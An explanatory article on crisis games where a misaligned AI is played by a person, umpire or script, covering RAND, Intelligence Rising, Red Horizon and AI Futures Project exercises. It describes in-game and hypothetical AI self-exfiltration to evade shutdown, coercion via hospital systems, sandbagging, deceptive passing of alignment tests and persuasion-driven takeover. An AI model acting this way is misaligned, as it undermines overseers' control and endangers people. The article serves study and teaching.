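# Playing a misaligned AI in crisis games: briefs, powers and the limits of human role-play

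## What is a crisis game, and what does it mean to play the AI in one?

A crisis game is an exercise in which people take the roles of decision-makers and respond, turn by turn, to an unfolding emergency. Armed forces, emergency services, businesses and universities all run them. In some recent games, the emergency involves an artificial intelligence, and an AI player decides what that AI does. The AI player can be a person, a team or a language model (an AI system that replies to text with text, such as those behind chat assistants). The AI player often has goals unknown to the other players, who have to judge from the AI's conduct how far to trust it.

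Crisis games descend from military wargames but need not involve war. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* defines a wargame as a representation of conflict or competition in which "people make decisions and respond to the consequences of those decisions", in a setting where they can safely fail. A wargame also needs friction, meaning anything that makes the decisions hard, such as an opponent, a shortage of money, a negotiation or a missing piece of information. The handbook requires human decision-makers and classifies a run in which software makes all the decisions as simulation-assisted analysis. A game with a language model in one seat and people in the others would presumably still qualify as a wargame.

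### Players, umpire and turns

Each player takes a role, such as a president, a defence minister or the head of an AI company, and gets a brief, the private instructions that set out the role's goals, knowledge, powers and limits. The umpire runs the game and decides what happens as a result of the players' actions. Some designers call this person the facilitator, the game master or control. Big military exercises divide the job among many people.

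*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes a game about the development of AI. Each turn, players negotiate with one another and choose private actions, such as espionage or a secret research project, and public ones, such as a new regulation. The umpire decides what happens, sometimes using a random number, and tells either the team concerned or the whole room in a "world update" that opens the next turn. Each turn stands for one or two years, and a game lasts four to eight turns. In the debrief, the umpire reveals what the players could not see, and the players can dispute the rulings.

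The umpire's rulings on whether an action succeeds and what follows from it are called adjudication. Suppose a player orders spies to steal a rival company's AI model. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) sets out four ways to decide the outcome. In free adjudication, the umpire rules from experience and judgement. In rigid adjudication, fixed rules and data determine the outcome, often with dice. Semi-rigid adjudication starts from the rules but lets the umpire overrule them. In consensual adjudication, the players and the umpire agree on the outcome.

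Rigid rules work best when the pieces represent things that have been measured. On 2 August 1990, the day Iraq invaded Kuwait, the US Joint Staff asked the designer Mark Herman at ten in the morning for a wargame of the crisis. He had one running by three in the afternoon because he could adapt a board game he had already published on a war in the Gulf. Nobody has comparable data for an AI more capable than any in existence. Games about such systems therefore rely on the umpire's judgement, and Avin and colleagues concede that outcomes in their free-form games depended heavily on the umpire's own view of how the world works. The UK Ministry of Defence also warns that adjudicators can become the dominant player.

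Most games about AI are tabletop exercises or something similar. In a tabletop exercise, people play through a crisis by discussing it around a table, usually in a few hours and with light rules. The Naval Postgraduate School, which trains American officers, describes the umpire of such a "seminar" game as someone who applies loose rules with common sense. In the most rigid games, lookup tables or a computer settle every clash, and the umpire has little to decide.

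Some exercises also fall short of being games. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency's *Exercise Descriptions* describes a basic tabletop exercise in which a facilitator presents an emergency, the scenario stays constant, and the group works through a list of problems. The political scientist Rex Brynen, quoted in the UK handbook, would call that a structured discussion. For him, a seminar game needs causes that interact, opponents, and decisions whose effects the players must deal with later. Having someone play the AI partly meets that test, because one participant then has their own reasons to react.

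### What "misaligned" means

An AI is misaligned when its goals conflict with those its developers or users intended. It need not wish anyone harm. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, AI researcher Steven Adler describes playing the AI in an exercise, where he rolled dice at the start to find out what his character valued. The AI he got "isn't evil", but it would choose its own preservation over doing what was right for humanity if the two ever conflicted.

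A misaligned AI may write good code and answer questions honestly for months because nothing in the work threatens it. Then an engineer finds a fault and proposes to shut the system down. An AI with the intended goals would help with the shutdown, but this one has a reason to hide the fault or to persuade the engineer's manager that the repair can wait. Its goals have not changed, but they now conflict with the developers' goals for the first time. Players who have not seen the brief have no past misdeed that would make them suspect the AI.

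### Actor or scenery

A designer could put this AI into a game without giving it a player. NATO's handbook distinguishes an opposing force, which is an active adversary, from scripted injects, which are events that the organisers write in advance and feed to the players. An AI controlled by the umpire can work like an inject. For example, the umpire announces that a model has copied itself to servers abroad, and the players respond much as they would to a flood.

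A misaligned AI is hard to script because, unlike a flood, it may well react to the measures taken against it. Players who cut the power to a data centre ought to face an AI that anticipated the cut and had already made itself useful to another government. A script can provide for that only if its writer guessed what the players would do. William McCarty Little of the US Navy made the general point in 1912, when he attributed the power of wargames to "a live, vigorous enemy in the next room waiting feverishly" for mistakes. The UK handbook still describes adversarial play as perhaps the key characteristic of wargaming.

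The argument holds only if the AI would plan and adapt. Avin and colleagues, drawing on the policy scholar Edward Parson, say role-play is worth the trouble when the outcome depends on the interacting decisions of several agents. An AI that schemes to stay switched on is such an agent, but a trading system that malfunctions and dumps shares is not, and a designer can script it with very little loss. A designer who assigns a player to the AI is therefore assuming that the game's danger comes from an AI that plans and adapts.

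### Three purposes

Organisers run games about AI to teach the participants, to rehearse a response, or to explore what an AI might do. These purposes favour different designs for the AI.

A crisis game teaches through what the players experience. In *Intelligence Rising*, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge describes the game of that name, which grew out of Avin's work. One of the game's aims is to make radical change from AI feel plausible to policy teams and students. A session lasts only about four hours. An AI player who conceals everything until the last minute teaches the others little before the debrief, and one who wins in the first turn leaves them nothing to do for the rest of the session. Teachers therefore have good reason to keep some control over the AI player, and NATO Allied Command Transformation notes that organisers often direct the opposing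 sides for similar reasons.

Rehearsal starts from a plan or procedure that the participants already have, or ought to have. FEMA judges a tabletop partly by how well the participants assess proposed changes to their policies and plans. Exercises on AI have begun to take a similar form. *Responding to the Unknown* (Tkeshelashvili and Tang, 2025) reports a session in Washington on 8 April 2025 in which participants worked through crisis scenarios about AI and national security. A designer who wants to rehearse a plan needs the AI to test the parts that matter, and to test them the same way with each group so that the results can be compared. A script suits this purpose, but it tests the plan only against incidents that the testers could think of.

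An exploratory game, by contrast, needs an AI player with room to surprise the person who wrote the scenario. Avin and colleagues give their players a rule of thumb that about one action in ten should be something the player thinks is only 10% likely. Umpires also need to hold back from softening extreme results, because in an exploratory game about AI, such a result may be the finding. Umpires commonly soften results to keep a game on course, but the UK handbook cautions that this can hide how vulnerable a plan is to bad luck.

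Exploration also offers the most and is the hardest to do well. According to the UK handbook, a wargame can show that something is plausible but not that it is probable, and no two runs come out alike. Learning how an AI would behave is harder still, because the participants are people playing the part of one. CSER doesn't face this problem when it wants to use its game to study how officials and students think about AI, because the participants are themselves the subject.

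These three purposes can conflict in a single game. The naval analyst Francis McHugh advised in 1966 that a game should aim mainly either to give commanders experience or to give them information. The UK handbook repeats this advice but acknowledges that each kind of game provides some of the other's benefit. If the umpire restrains the AI so that the class learns about warning signs, the record of the AI's actions will partly reflect what the umpire wanted to teach.

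### How the AI got a seat

The Prussian army took up the modern wargame in 1824, after a demonstration to the chief of its general staff, and other armies soon copied it. Playing the enemy became a skill in its own right. Between 1942 and 1945 the Royal Navy's Western Approaches Tactical Unit used games to study German submarines, starting with how a U-boat might best approach a convoy at night. The games suggested, correctly, that the boats were slipping in among the merchant ships instead of firing from outside the convoy. The US Navy had gamed a war with Japan for years before it began. Admiral Nimitz said in 1950 that the games had predicted everything that happened in the war except the kamikaze attacks. He was speaking to the college that had run the games, so he was probably being generous, but the players seem to have missed the tactic they would have been least likely to choose themselves.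 That looks like mirror-imaging, the error of assuming that an adversary thinks as you do, and a person who plays an AI has at least as much reason to worry about it.

Human experts still do most of the work of simulating an adversary. George Mason University's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes this traditional practice as sometimes effective but costly, hard to scale and vulnerable to individual analysts' biases. The NATO exercise behind the report tested using AI instead, which is the reverse of asking a person to simulate an AI.

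Games about the future of AI came much later, and at first no one played the AI. Shahar Avin, a researcher at CSER, took part in a three-person role-play while visiting Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2017. It "did not end well", but it gave him the idea for a game that he and others have developed since 2018. By February 2020 they had run over 30 events with between 3 and 70 participants. Players represented governments, companies, campaign groups and international bodies; a later eight-player version had roles for leaders from Washington, Beijing, Alphabet and Tencent. The players researched, sold, regulated and stole AI. In one game in Cambridge, the umpire's closing bulletin for 2035 announced the arrival of artificial general intelligence (a system with roughly the full range of human mental abilities) and reported that sources' confidence in its safety ranged from 25% to 75%.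 No player had to decide which of those sources was right, or what goals the system had.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI development, reversed the arrangement. In a proposal published when Avin's game was already in circulation, the players together play an AI that is secretly misaligned and intent on taking over the world, while the umpire plays the company that built it, the scientists and the politicians. Later exercises combined the two ideas. Adler joined one created by the team behind *AI 2027*, a forecast in which superhuman AI arrives by the end of 2027. He played the AI at a table of about a dozen people. Others played a US president and a chief of staff, and one man represented the whole AI safety community.

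### Four choices for the designer

The designer of such a game must decide who plays the AI. The umpire can control the AI or hand it to a person, a team or a language model. The designer must also decide on the AI's goals and whether its player reads them in the brief, draws them by lot, as Adler did, or makes them up.

Crisis games usually define the AI's abilities with a capability level, which sets what it can do at a given turn in each area, from writing software to persuading people. Adler's character grew more capable with every half-hour round, each of which represented a few months, but Adler had only his own abilities to plan with. He says that his plans were "probably all worse than what an actual superintelligence could dream up".

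Finally, the designer has to decide whether the AI player may read the other players' private messages, whether it can act without an order from a human, and how many actions it gets before the humans have their turn.

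## Should a person play the AI, or should the umpire control it?

Designers can choose from a range of ways to run the AI in a game, from having the organisers script its every move in advance to letting a player control it without oversight.

With a fixed script, the organisers decide before play what the AI will do, and the umpire reads it out. The script may branch, so that players who shut down a network hear a different announcement from players who leave it running, but both are written in advance. An improvising umpire makes up the AI's response during play, much as umpires make up the response of the press or the stock market. With a proposing player, a participant plays the AI and chooses what it will try, but the umpire may refuse, change or delay the choice. A free player has the final word on what the AI attempts. The umpire still rules on whether the attempt works, as with a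 player acting as a president or chief executive, but cannot forbid it on the grounds that an AI would never do it.

Two long-running series of games about advanced AI have no AI player. RAND, an American policy research organisation, uses scripts in its series. In the other, *Intelligence Rising*, the umpire and the dice determine what the AI turns out to be.

### A scripted AI: Robot Insurgency

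*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on a tabletop exercise that RAND ran four times over two months from spring 2025. The exercise takes two hours, requires no preparation by participants and is designed for ten to 16 people. Participants played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president in a crisis, while the facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Participants spoke for the interests of their post but did not have to imitate anyone who had held it.

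The game has two turns. In the first, a huge cyberattack has hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, and 26 people in Los Angeles are dead. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. An expert briefs the participants and takes questions. The participants then discuss courses of action that their fictional staffs have drawn up, and recommend one to the president. In the second turn, a week later, intelligence confirms that AI agents (programs that pursue tasks on their own) carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories. Nobody controls them or knows their goals, and they do not communicate. No one plays the agents, which exist only in the prepared scenario.

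Smith and colleagues' figures for the four groups add up to 50 participants, of whom 17 were current or former US officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The fourth group was all officials, while the third had one official and 11 analysts.

All four groups struggled to work out who was behind the attack. If it was China, participants considered it an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and seek its close help at the same time, so participants asked for a way to trace such attacks quickly. They also settled on measures that would make sense whoever was responsible: strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure,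 isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles.

In the second turn, every group wanted to strike back at the agents but did not know how. Ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. Participants asked for a back channel to Beijing, backups for essential services, and a response plan written before any crisis. Many thought that an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible by that stage. That conclusion was partly a result of the script, in which the agents had already spread around the world before the participants learned that they existed.

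The agents could not respond to anything the participants did, because the second turn was scripted in advance and there was no third turn in which the agents could react to a counterattack. Isolating a data centre looked like a no-regret measure, but no one had the job of countering it on the agents' behalf.

Participants also said they needed to understand a rogue AI's motives and psychology before they could communicate with it. That is sensible in a real emergency, but in this exercise the agents were silent and the scenario didn't specify any motives, so even a thorough investigation could not have revealed them.

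Communications are the clearest example of what a live opponent could add. All four groups recommended responses that depended on large-scale coordination with companies, allies and civil society. Participants in only one group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telecommunications needed for that coordination. An AI player could have raised the problem in every run by forging an order from the president.

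RAND's purpose makes these gaps easier to accept. Smith and colleagues wanted many different groups to list the questions officials would ask and the capabilities and plans they would turn to. Rich Girven of RAND says the wider series, Infinite Potential, aims at preparedness, not prediction. When he wrote, RAND had run 52 sessions across nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours. RAND has since put the total in the hundreds on its *"Day After" AGI Games* page. Finding a capable person to play the AI in every session would have been a serious burden.

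Some of the scenarios also give such a person little to do. RAND's first published report in the series, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* by Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), is an example. In Girven's summary of the scenario, China announces a $200 billion programme to reach artificial general intelligence within a year, and an American company claims to have reached it already. Governments and the company make the difficult decisions.

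A script also lets researchers test the effect of one change at a time. Smith and colleagues plan to run Robot Insurgency again with participants who can trace the attack quickly, or with better-protected infrastructure, to see how much each advantage helps. If a live player made the agents behave differently each time, nobody could tell whether the advantage or the agents' behavior had changed the outcome. The RAND team did make small changes to the scenario between the first four runs to sharpen the discussion.

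### An AI settled by dice: Intelligence Rising

*Intelligence Rising* gives its umpires much more to decide. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 of its games, totalling almost 200 hours of play, which three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

Players usually form four teams, two representing the governments of the United States and China and two representing technology firms such as Alphabet, Microsoft, Baidu or Tencent. Each turn, a team chooses two "policy actions", anything from a new law to a cyberattack, and divides its research capacity among AI projects. Research follows a technology tree, a chart of which advances depend on which others. Teams commit to their choices before learning what the others chose, and may keep some of their own secret. The facilitator then works out the results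 of all the choices at once, using scores for each team's budget and its military, cyber and "soft" power.

The top of the technology tree holds what the designers call radically transformative AI, a system that would change society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did. It can be a single AI that pursues its own goals or a broad collection of AI services. No team plays it. A team that deploys such a system rolls dice for what Gruetzemacher and colleagues call a safety check. If several teams deploy at the end of the game, each rolls separately, and one unsafe system spoils the ending for everyone. The facilitator then narrates what happens. Facilitators differed slightly in how they ran the game, including in how they decided how safe an advanced AI was.

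In the published game, dice rolls and a facilitator determine how the advanced AI behaves, usually after the humans have made their last important choice. This design suits a game about how people act in a race. In almost all the games, facilitators explicitly offered the deploying team a chance to hold back, and no team delayed because of imminent safety concerns, even though the groups often included people working on AI safety. The game produced this result without anyone playing the AI.

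The drawback is that the AI plays no part in events before its release. A misaligned system might spend the preceding months helping to write its own safety tests, or persuading its developers that a rival was about to overtake them. In *Intelligence Rising*, a company can be reckless or unlucky, but its own AI will deceive it only if a facilitator thinks to add this. Players who roll badly learn that their system was unsafe, but they had no chance to notice earlier.

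### An AI at the controls: Red Horizon

An AI briefly took over one side in a crisis game at Harvard, apparently by accident. The game, Red Horizon, puts up to 70 senior people from government, the armed forces and industry into American, Chinese, Russian and NATO teams. Dozens of "wargame specialists" operate the teams' digital communication and combat systems. *Race Against the AI*, from Harvard's Davis Center, recounts that in 2018 a software crash put the game's AI software in charge of the American forces, with the sole aim of winning. It prepared a nuclear first strike against Russia and China. The Americans rebooted their system, found a countdown running from 50 seconds, and had a specialist cancel the launches by hand. One participant recalled that about five seconds were left. The other three teams kept negotiating and heard about it only in the final debrief.

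The Davis Center attributes the takeover to the crash and does not say the organisers planned it, so the incident is poor evidence of how a designer would run an AI. It does suggest why a designer might want to keep some control over one. A program with complete control and a crude aim came close to ending a game for up to 70 people in under a minute, and the Americans could do nothing except switch it off. It was also a shock only because no one had reason to expect it. A participant said that nobody had come in thinking that "Skynet", the murderous computer of the *Terminator* films, was a possibility.

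### How the options compare

The table sets out the main differences, though several entries depend on how skilful the umpire and player are. A designer can also mix the options, for example by scripting the first turn and bringing in a player for the second.

| | Fixed script | Improvising umpire | Proposing player | Free player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response to human moves | Only where the script has a branch | Any move | Any move, if the umpire agrees | Any move |
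| Whom the AI can surprise | The other players | The other players | The umpire too, though the umpire can say no | Everyone |
| Hiding that there is an AI | Easy | Easy | Hard with the AI player in the room | Hard with the AI player in the room |
| Umpire's work during play | Light | Heavy | Heavy | Moderate |
| Umpire's influence on the AI | Little during play, but the writer's is total | Almost total | Large | Limited to rulings on success |
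| Repeatability | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Best use | Rehearsing a plan | Teaching about human decisions | Teaching about a scheming AI | Exploring what an AI might do |

A script cannot cover every course the game might take, because the branches multiply too quickly. If players choose among four measures in each of three turns, the game has 64 possible histories, and players will soon think of measures the script doesn't include. An umpire can improvise a response to these, but must also work out what the markets, the allies and the public are doing at the same time. The facilitators of *Intelligence Rising* found it hard to keep track of the whole world in online games, with many private messages and video chats going on at once. A person playing the AI has only one character to think about and can spend the whole turn on it.

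That player may also have better ideas than an umpire would. Avin and colleagues cite research by Green, Graefe and Armstrong in which experts and novices forecast conflicts badly when asked only to imagine themselves in another person's position, but did much better when they took the roles and interacted with one another. An umpire who invents the AI's moves alone is in much the same position as the people who forecast badly. But those conflicts were between humans, so the research supports having a person play the AI only if a human can stand in for an AI at all.

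An umpire can control the AI without revealing that it exists, while a separate player can be kept unaware of the teams' secret plans. The first turn of Robot Insurgency depends on participants not knowing that an AI is behind the attack. A player sitting at the table with a card marked "AI" would give that away, so the organisers would have to put the player in another room or under a false identity. But an umpire who reads every team's private orders knows far more than the AI should, and would find it hard to plan the AI's defence against a secret raid while pretending not to have heard of it.

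Bias is harder to deal with because an umpire who controls the AI both makes its moves and judges whether they succeed. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026), a preprint, gives some idea of how unstable free judgement can be. Epstein took 378 player actions from nine games of an exercise with scripted players, kept the dice rolls the same, and had AI judges set the odds of success. When the judges set the odds freely, 14 to 16% of outcomes changed between success and failure on a second ruling, compared with 3 to 6% when they started from a rulebook's odds and could adjust them. One of the exercise's four published findings rested on 15 rulings, and its frequency shifted with every re-run.

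These judges were language models, and human umpires may be more consistent or less so. Epstein also measured only whether rulings stayed the same, not whether they were right. Even so, a game's conclusions about its AI will often rest on a dozen rulings or fewer, such as whether the AI copied itself and whether anyone noticed. Using a free player does not remove this problem, because someone still has to rule on what the AI attempts. Using a proposing player may add to it, since the umpire decides what the AI tries as well as what it achieves. Epstein recommends some old remedies from wargaming, which are recording the reason for each ruling, rotating the umpires or using a panel, and opening the record to review afterwards. With a proposing player, the record should include every choice the umpire refused.

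### Arguments for a player and for the umpire

The best argument for having a person play the AI is that participants who survive a script may leave overconfident, since they have faced only what its writer thought of. An advocate of umpire control can reply that the player's ideas are also limited to what one person can think of. The umpire may be an expert on AI who has run the game 20 times, while the player may have read the brief that morning. A clever move by the player shows that a human could think of it, but an AI might not make the same move. This objection matters when organisers want to predict an AI's conduct, but much less when they want to find holes in a plan, because they benefit from knowing about a hole regardless of who finds it.

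One good argument for umpire control is that a player told to play a scheming AI will scheme, so the danger that the game seems to reveal was built in from the start. In *Intelligence Rising*, by contrast, the dice can produce a safe system. But a designer can allow for that outcome with a human player too, by drawing the AI's goals at random, as in the exercise that Adler joined, and by including some harmless goals. A script can also build in the danger. RAND's agents were out of control and spreading in every run because the scenario required it.

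Fairness is another reason to have someone other than the umpire play the AI. Epstein mentions a rule of thumb among wargamers that players accept a defeat if they understand why they lost, though he could not trace it to a published source. If the umpire decides both the AI's moves and its luck, officials who lose may conclude that the umpire wanted them to lose, and dismiss the lesson. A separate person playing the AI can explain in the debrief what the AI knew, what it feared and which of its plans failed.

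A script with a few branches is usually enough to rehearse a procedure, but supporting a claim that the procedure would hold up against an AI that resists requires a player, preferably one who is free to choose the AI's actions.

### Cutting off a data centre, four ways

Suppose that in the third turn of a game, the players who run an AI company grow suspicious of their most capable model and cut its access to a data centre in Virginia. They do not know that the model's goal is to keep running.

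With a fixed script, the umpire looks for a branch that covers the cut. If there is one, the umpire announces that the model's activity in Virginia has stopped and that, two days later, a copy has appeared on servers in Singapore. Every group that orders the cut hears the same news, so the organisers can compare how ten groups handle the copy. If the writer expected the players to telephone the White House instead, the umpire has no prepared answer. The umpire can then improvise or read out the next event anyway, in which case the players will notice that their decision made no difference.

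An improvising umpire has perhaps a minute to decide whether the model anticipated the cut. The umpire heard the company's players plan it in private and has to disregard that knowledge, unless the model could have read their messages. The time left in the game also affects the ruling. An umpire with an hour left may decide that a copy is running in Singapore because that gives everyone something to do, but with ten minutes left may decide that the cut worked.

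A player who proposes the AI's actions to the umpire has worried since the game began that the model's access would be cut. In the second turn she wrote to the umpire that the model would rent servers in Singapore through a customer's account. The umpire gave this a 40% chance, and the dice roll succeeded. Now she wants to start the copy of the model there and also disable some hospital systems that run from Virginia, to pressure the company into restoring access. The umpire allows the copy but refuses the attack on the hospitals, because the students have only an hour left and would spend all of it on the hospitals. Unless someone records the refusal, a later reader will think the player chose not to attack them.

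A free player with the same servers in Singapore leaves them idle. The model accepts the cut in its access and offers to help the engineers look for the fault. The umpire expected a fight and has half written a bulletin about one, but cannot overrule the player's choice. The company's players take the model's cooperation as a sign that they misjudged it, so they restore its access in the next turn and learn about the Singapore servers only in the debrief.

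## How have published AGI exercises used an AI player?

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group that Daniel Kokotajlo directs, runs what seems to be the best-documented exercise in which someone plays the AI. The group wrote *AI 2027* and has used the game both to develop that forecast and to present it to others. Even so, the project has described the format in only a few paragraphs, and most public accounts of how the AI behaves in play come from people who attended.

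### The AI Futures Project's exercise

In a funding appeal, the AI Futures Project (2025) describes a game of about four hours for eight to 14 players. Each player takes an actor such as the US president, China or the chief executive of the leading AI company, and tries to behave as that actor would. The AI player differs from the other players because no superhuman AI exists whose habits they could study.

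The other roles vary, and some sessions have had players for Europe, rival AI companies and people working on AI safety. The organisers of a public session in Munich, based on the same exercise, advertised parts for Sam Altman, Xi Jinping, Elon Musk, the US National Security Agency and the *New York Times*. They planned ten-minute turns, each representing a month. Sessions also vary in length. One participant remembered an exercise that lasted more than six hours, and thought that a similar game of an hour and a half had taught about as much. In both, the participant would have liked full and accurate responses to the players' more inventive plans, but the umpire only had time for quick rulings.

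The standard game opens in April 2027 of the forecast. An American company has just built a superhuman coder, an AI that programs better than the best human engineers. China has stolen the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and can run its own copy. Research is speeding up in both countries.

The designers start there because they consider it the last point in their scenario that is close to a robust prediction. They think governments are unlikely to intervene on a large scale before a company has automated research engineering, and that no company's security is likely to be good enough to keep China out in the near future. After that point, they expect major governments to consider extreme moves, and the players decide what happens. Most runs end with superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best humans at almost every mental task. They report cyberattacks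 in every game, an invasion of Taiwan in some and a third world war in a few. The AI turns out to follow human intentions in some games and to be misaligned in others.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) also sets how fast the AI improves, using a multiplier on research progress. With a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much progress on its algorithms in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier takes into account the time spent waiting for experiments to run, but leaves out gains from using more computing power, which account for about half of current progress. In the scenario, the leading company reaches 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 by January 2027, three months before the game opens. With a multiplier of 3, a round that stands for three months contains nine months of ordinary progress on algorithms, and the multiplier keeps rising. Over 2027 the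 AIs go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues thought it plausible that this last stretch would go up to five times faster or slower. Whoever runs a game has to pick one speed, but the players can still change it. The humans may agree to stop, or the AI player may decline to do the research, and participants report games in which each of these happened.

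*AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, and its forecast now sets the game's opening position and pace. Players who find the forecast more believable after playing have seen a dramatisation of it, so their change of mind is not independent support for it.

By 2025 the number of games had grown to about 30 or 35. The AI Futures Project gives both figures in its appeal, presumably because the team updated only one. Demand spread by word of mouth, and two participants told the team the exercise had made them change careers. The team planned several sessions for senior officials in Washington in May 2025 and hoped, if they went well, to reach hundreds of people there that year.

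The present format would be hard to expand to that scale. Austin Chen, who approved the appeal for the funding site Manifund, had not played the game but understood that it was expensive because it needs an expert facilitator in the room. He suggested a web version run with language models, or a commercial board game. Jonas Vollmer, then the project's chief operating officer, replied that the team might work on both, as well as an online version for human players. The AI Futures Project's staff page now lists tabletop exercises among its managing director's duties, alongside hiring, communications and media relations.

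### What the AI player receives

The AI player starts by drawing the AI's goals at random from options that include aligned goals, misaligned goals and combinations of the two. In at least one game, the other players did not know which kind the AI had.

The draw reflects a recurring claim in *AI 2027* that an AI company can write a model spec (a document on how its AI should behave and whose instructions come first) and train a model to follow it, but cannot yet look inside the model to check whether the training worked. In the scenario, the company's researchers wonder whether their model is committed to honesty, is honest only as a means to something else, or has learned to be honest only about things its trainers can check. All three kinds of model might give the same answers in a test. A designer who accepts this has a reason to choose the AI's goals at random, since the company in the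 game would not know them either.

One of the goals an AI player can draw is to follow the spec, the developer's document on how its AI should behave. In one game the players used OpenAI's published model spec, so the AI player had a real document to interpret. The player also learns how capable the AI has become as the rounds pass.

### Steven Adler's game

Adler (2025) describes a session in which he played the AI in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*. The *AI 2027* forecast has two endings, in which the companies either race ahead or slow down, and the game was meant to explore others. A facilitator from the *AI 2027* team ran it. The organisers had chosen a character for each of the dozen participants, who drew on their experience in fields such as AI and national security. The group hoped to steer events to a peaceful ending.

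The AI's growing abilities included training even more powerful AIs. This ability matters more than most for the player's plans, because an AI that trains its successor could pass on its own goals, and the humans may depend on it to tell them how the training went.

Adler's dice roll could have given him an AI with the same values as humans, but he was glad to get a self-preserving one because he could find out what it is like to try to succeed as a misaligned AI. His account is sympathetic because he shares the organisers' belief that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as intended. A player who thought that problem was largely solved might have found the same result contrived.

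### Plan A and Optimal China

One participant has described two of the project's exercises. The main difference between them was which government took the danger seriously. The humans easily won the first exercise, and the AIs easily won the second.

The first game resembled Plan A, the course that the AI Futures Project recommends to American policymakers. The project's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a story in which decisive action by the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The American leadership in the game was therefore far more competent, and far more worried about AI, than the organisers expect a real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the pause held.

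The participant attributes the result to what each side could expect without a deal. The United States could have kept racing and would probably have won, with some risk that its AI would take over. China had no comparable prospect, so it was ready to accept almost any agreement that gave it a share of the future. It made a counterproposal but could not win over even economic partners such as Brazil, which were afraid to oppose the United States.

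In the second game, "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the competent and worried one. It considered both the risk of human extinction and American dominance through AI unacceptable. The other human players behaved as the organisers expect their real counterparts to. China had to persuade the United States, which had more computing power and more influence abroad, to agree to a pause. Even if China led the world in safety and put all its resources into closing the gap in computing power, it could still have nothing to offer an American government and a leading company that did not care about the risk of a takeover. It also had little time, because play began about nine months before superintelligence. Kokotajlo thought that China could have played more aggressively.

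The AI in "Optimal China" badly wanted power, but it had ethical limits on what it would do to get it. American companies tested it for misalignment and missed the problem because they mainly looked for outrageous behaviour, which the AI would have avoided anyway. The participant did not know of any good real tests for power-seeking or persuasion, and thought this was because realistic settings for them are hard to build.

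This game used OpenAI's model spec. To the extent that the AI wanted to follow the spec, it put principles such as human rights above obedience to its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives from whoever deploys it. When a power struggle broke out inside an American AI company, it therefore mattered a great deal who physically controlled the computers and could write the prompt. The AI player also had copies of the AI with different system prompts fight one another, which led readers to argue about how many separate AIs such a game should contain.

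At one point, conventional missiles destroyed data centres and much of the world's computing power with them. Taiwan, which makes most new chips, became more important because a month of its production was now a larger share of the computing power that remained. Whoever controlled its factories could therefore catch up faster.

The participant's main lesson was that an AI in these games can in effect take over the world early on, when it is very good at persuasion but not yet superhuman. Past a certain capability level, everyone in an important position needs an AI adviser to keep up, and the AIs can exploit any quarrel between humans. Even an AI that follows its spec and accepts correction can become dangerous this way, if the humans it has influenced rewrite the spec to match its values. The participant was not sure that real AIs would be as persuasive as the ones in the games. The doubt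 is reasonable, because an umpire can rule that a president has been won over. If the AI player had to persuade the person playing the president, the result would depend on the two players' skill and temper.

The two games are weak evidence of how a worried president would affect the outcome. The goals were drawn at random, the other players may have changed between games, and the participant played each scenario only once. A different draw of goals could have produced a different winner even if the change of government had no effect.

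### AI players who surprised the room

Some AI players have surprised the other participants. The circulating accounts are recollections that organisers and participants have posted online, and at least one is second-hand. People are also more likely to retell strange games than dull ones.

In one exercise, all the AIs were misaligned, and they more or less refused to start a rapid cycle of self-improvement because they did not believe they could control the resulting superintelligences. A misaligned AI faces the same problem in controlling its successor that its developers face in controlling it.

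Readers of the story disagreed about whether real AIs would do the same. One objected that an AI has the same excuse for going ahead as a human developer, which is that another company's AI will go ahead if it doesn't. The same reader expected AIs to come under pressure to believe whatever kept the research moving, such as that existing methods would probably be enough to align the next model. Another replied that humans rush partly because they are uncertain how real the danger is. This reader expected AIs to lose that uncertainty and coordinate more easily as they learn to think more clearly, while human abilities stay the same.

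Another objection was that refusing makes sense only if alignment is nearly impossible. If the problem is only slightly beyond human ability, an AI a little cleverer than its developers might solve it and then build the successor safely. The reply was that such an AI would already have put caution first, because it would be working on alignment instead of following its company's order to make models more capable. The disagreement depends on how hard alignment is for an AI at that level and whether rival AIs could trust one another to wait. In the exercise, the players settled the first question themselves when they decided what their AIs believed.

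In the second story, the Western side's AI was aligned, but everyone thought it was misaligned. Whenever the Western players tried to find out what it could do, the AI player announced that the AI was sandbagging (deliberately performing below its ability). The others were horrified. After the game, the AI player explained, roughly, that the AI had been ensuring a smooth transition to the world after AGI. The person who told this story had only heard it from others.

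If the story is accurate, the Western players made the opposite mistake to the companies in "Optimal China", which had passed a power-seeking AI because it never did anything outrageous. Sandbagging was a poor guide to this AI's goals, though it was sensible to be alarmed by it, since an AI that hides its abilities makes every other test unreliable. The AI player could have helped by explaining during the game why it was sandbagging, although a misaligned AI would have offered the same explanation.

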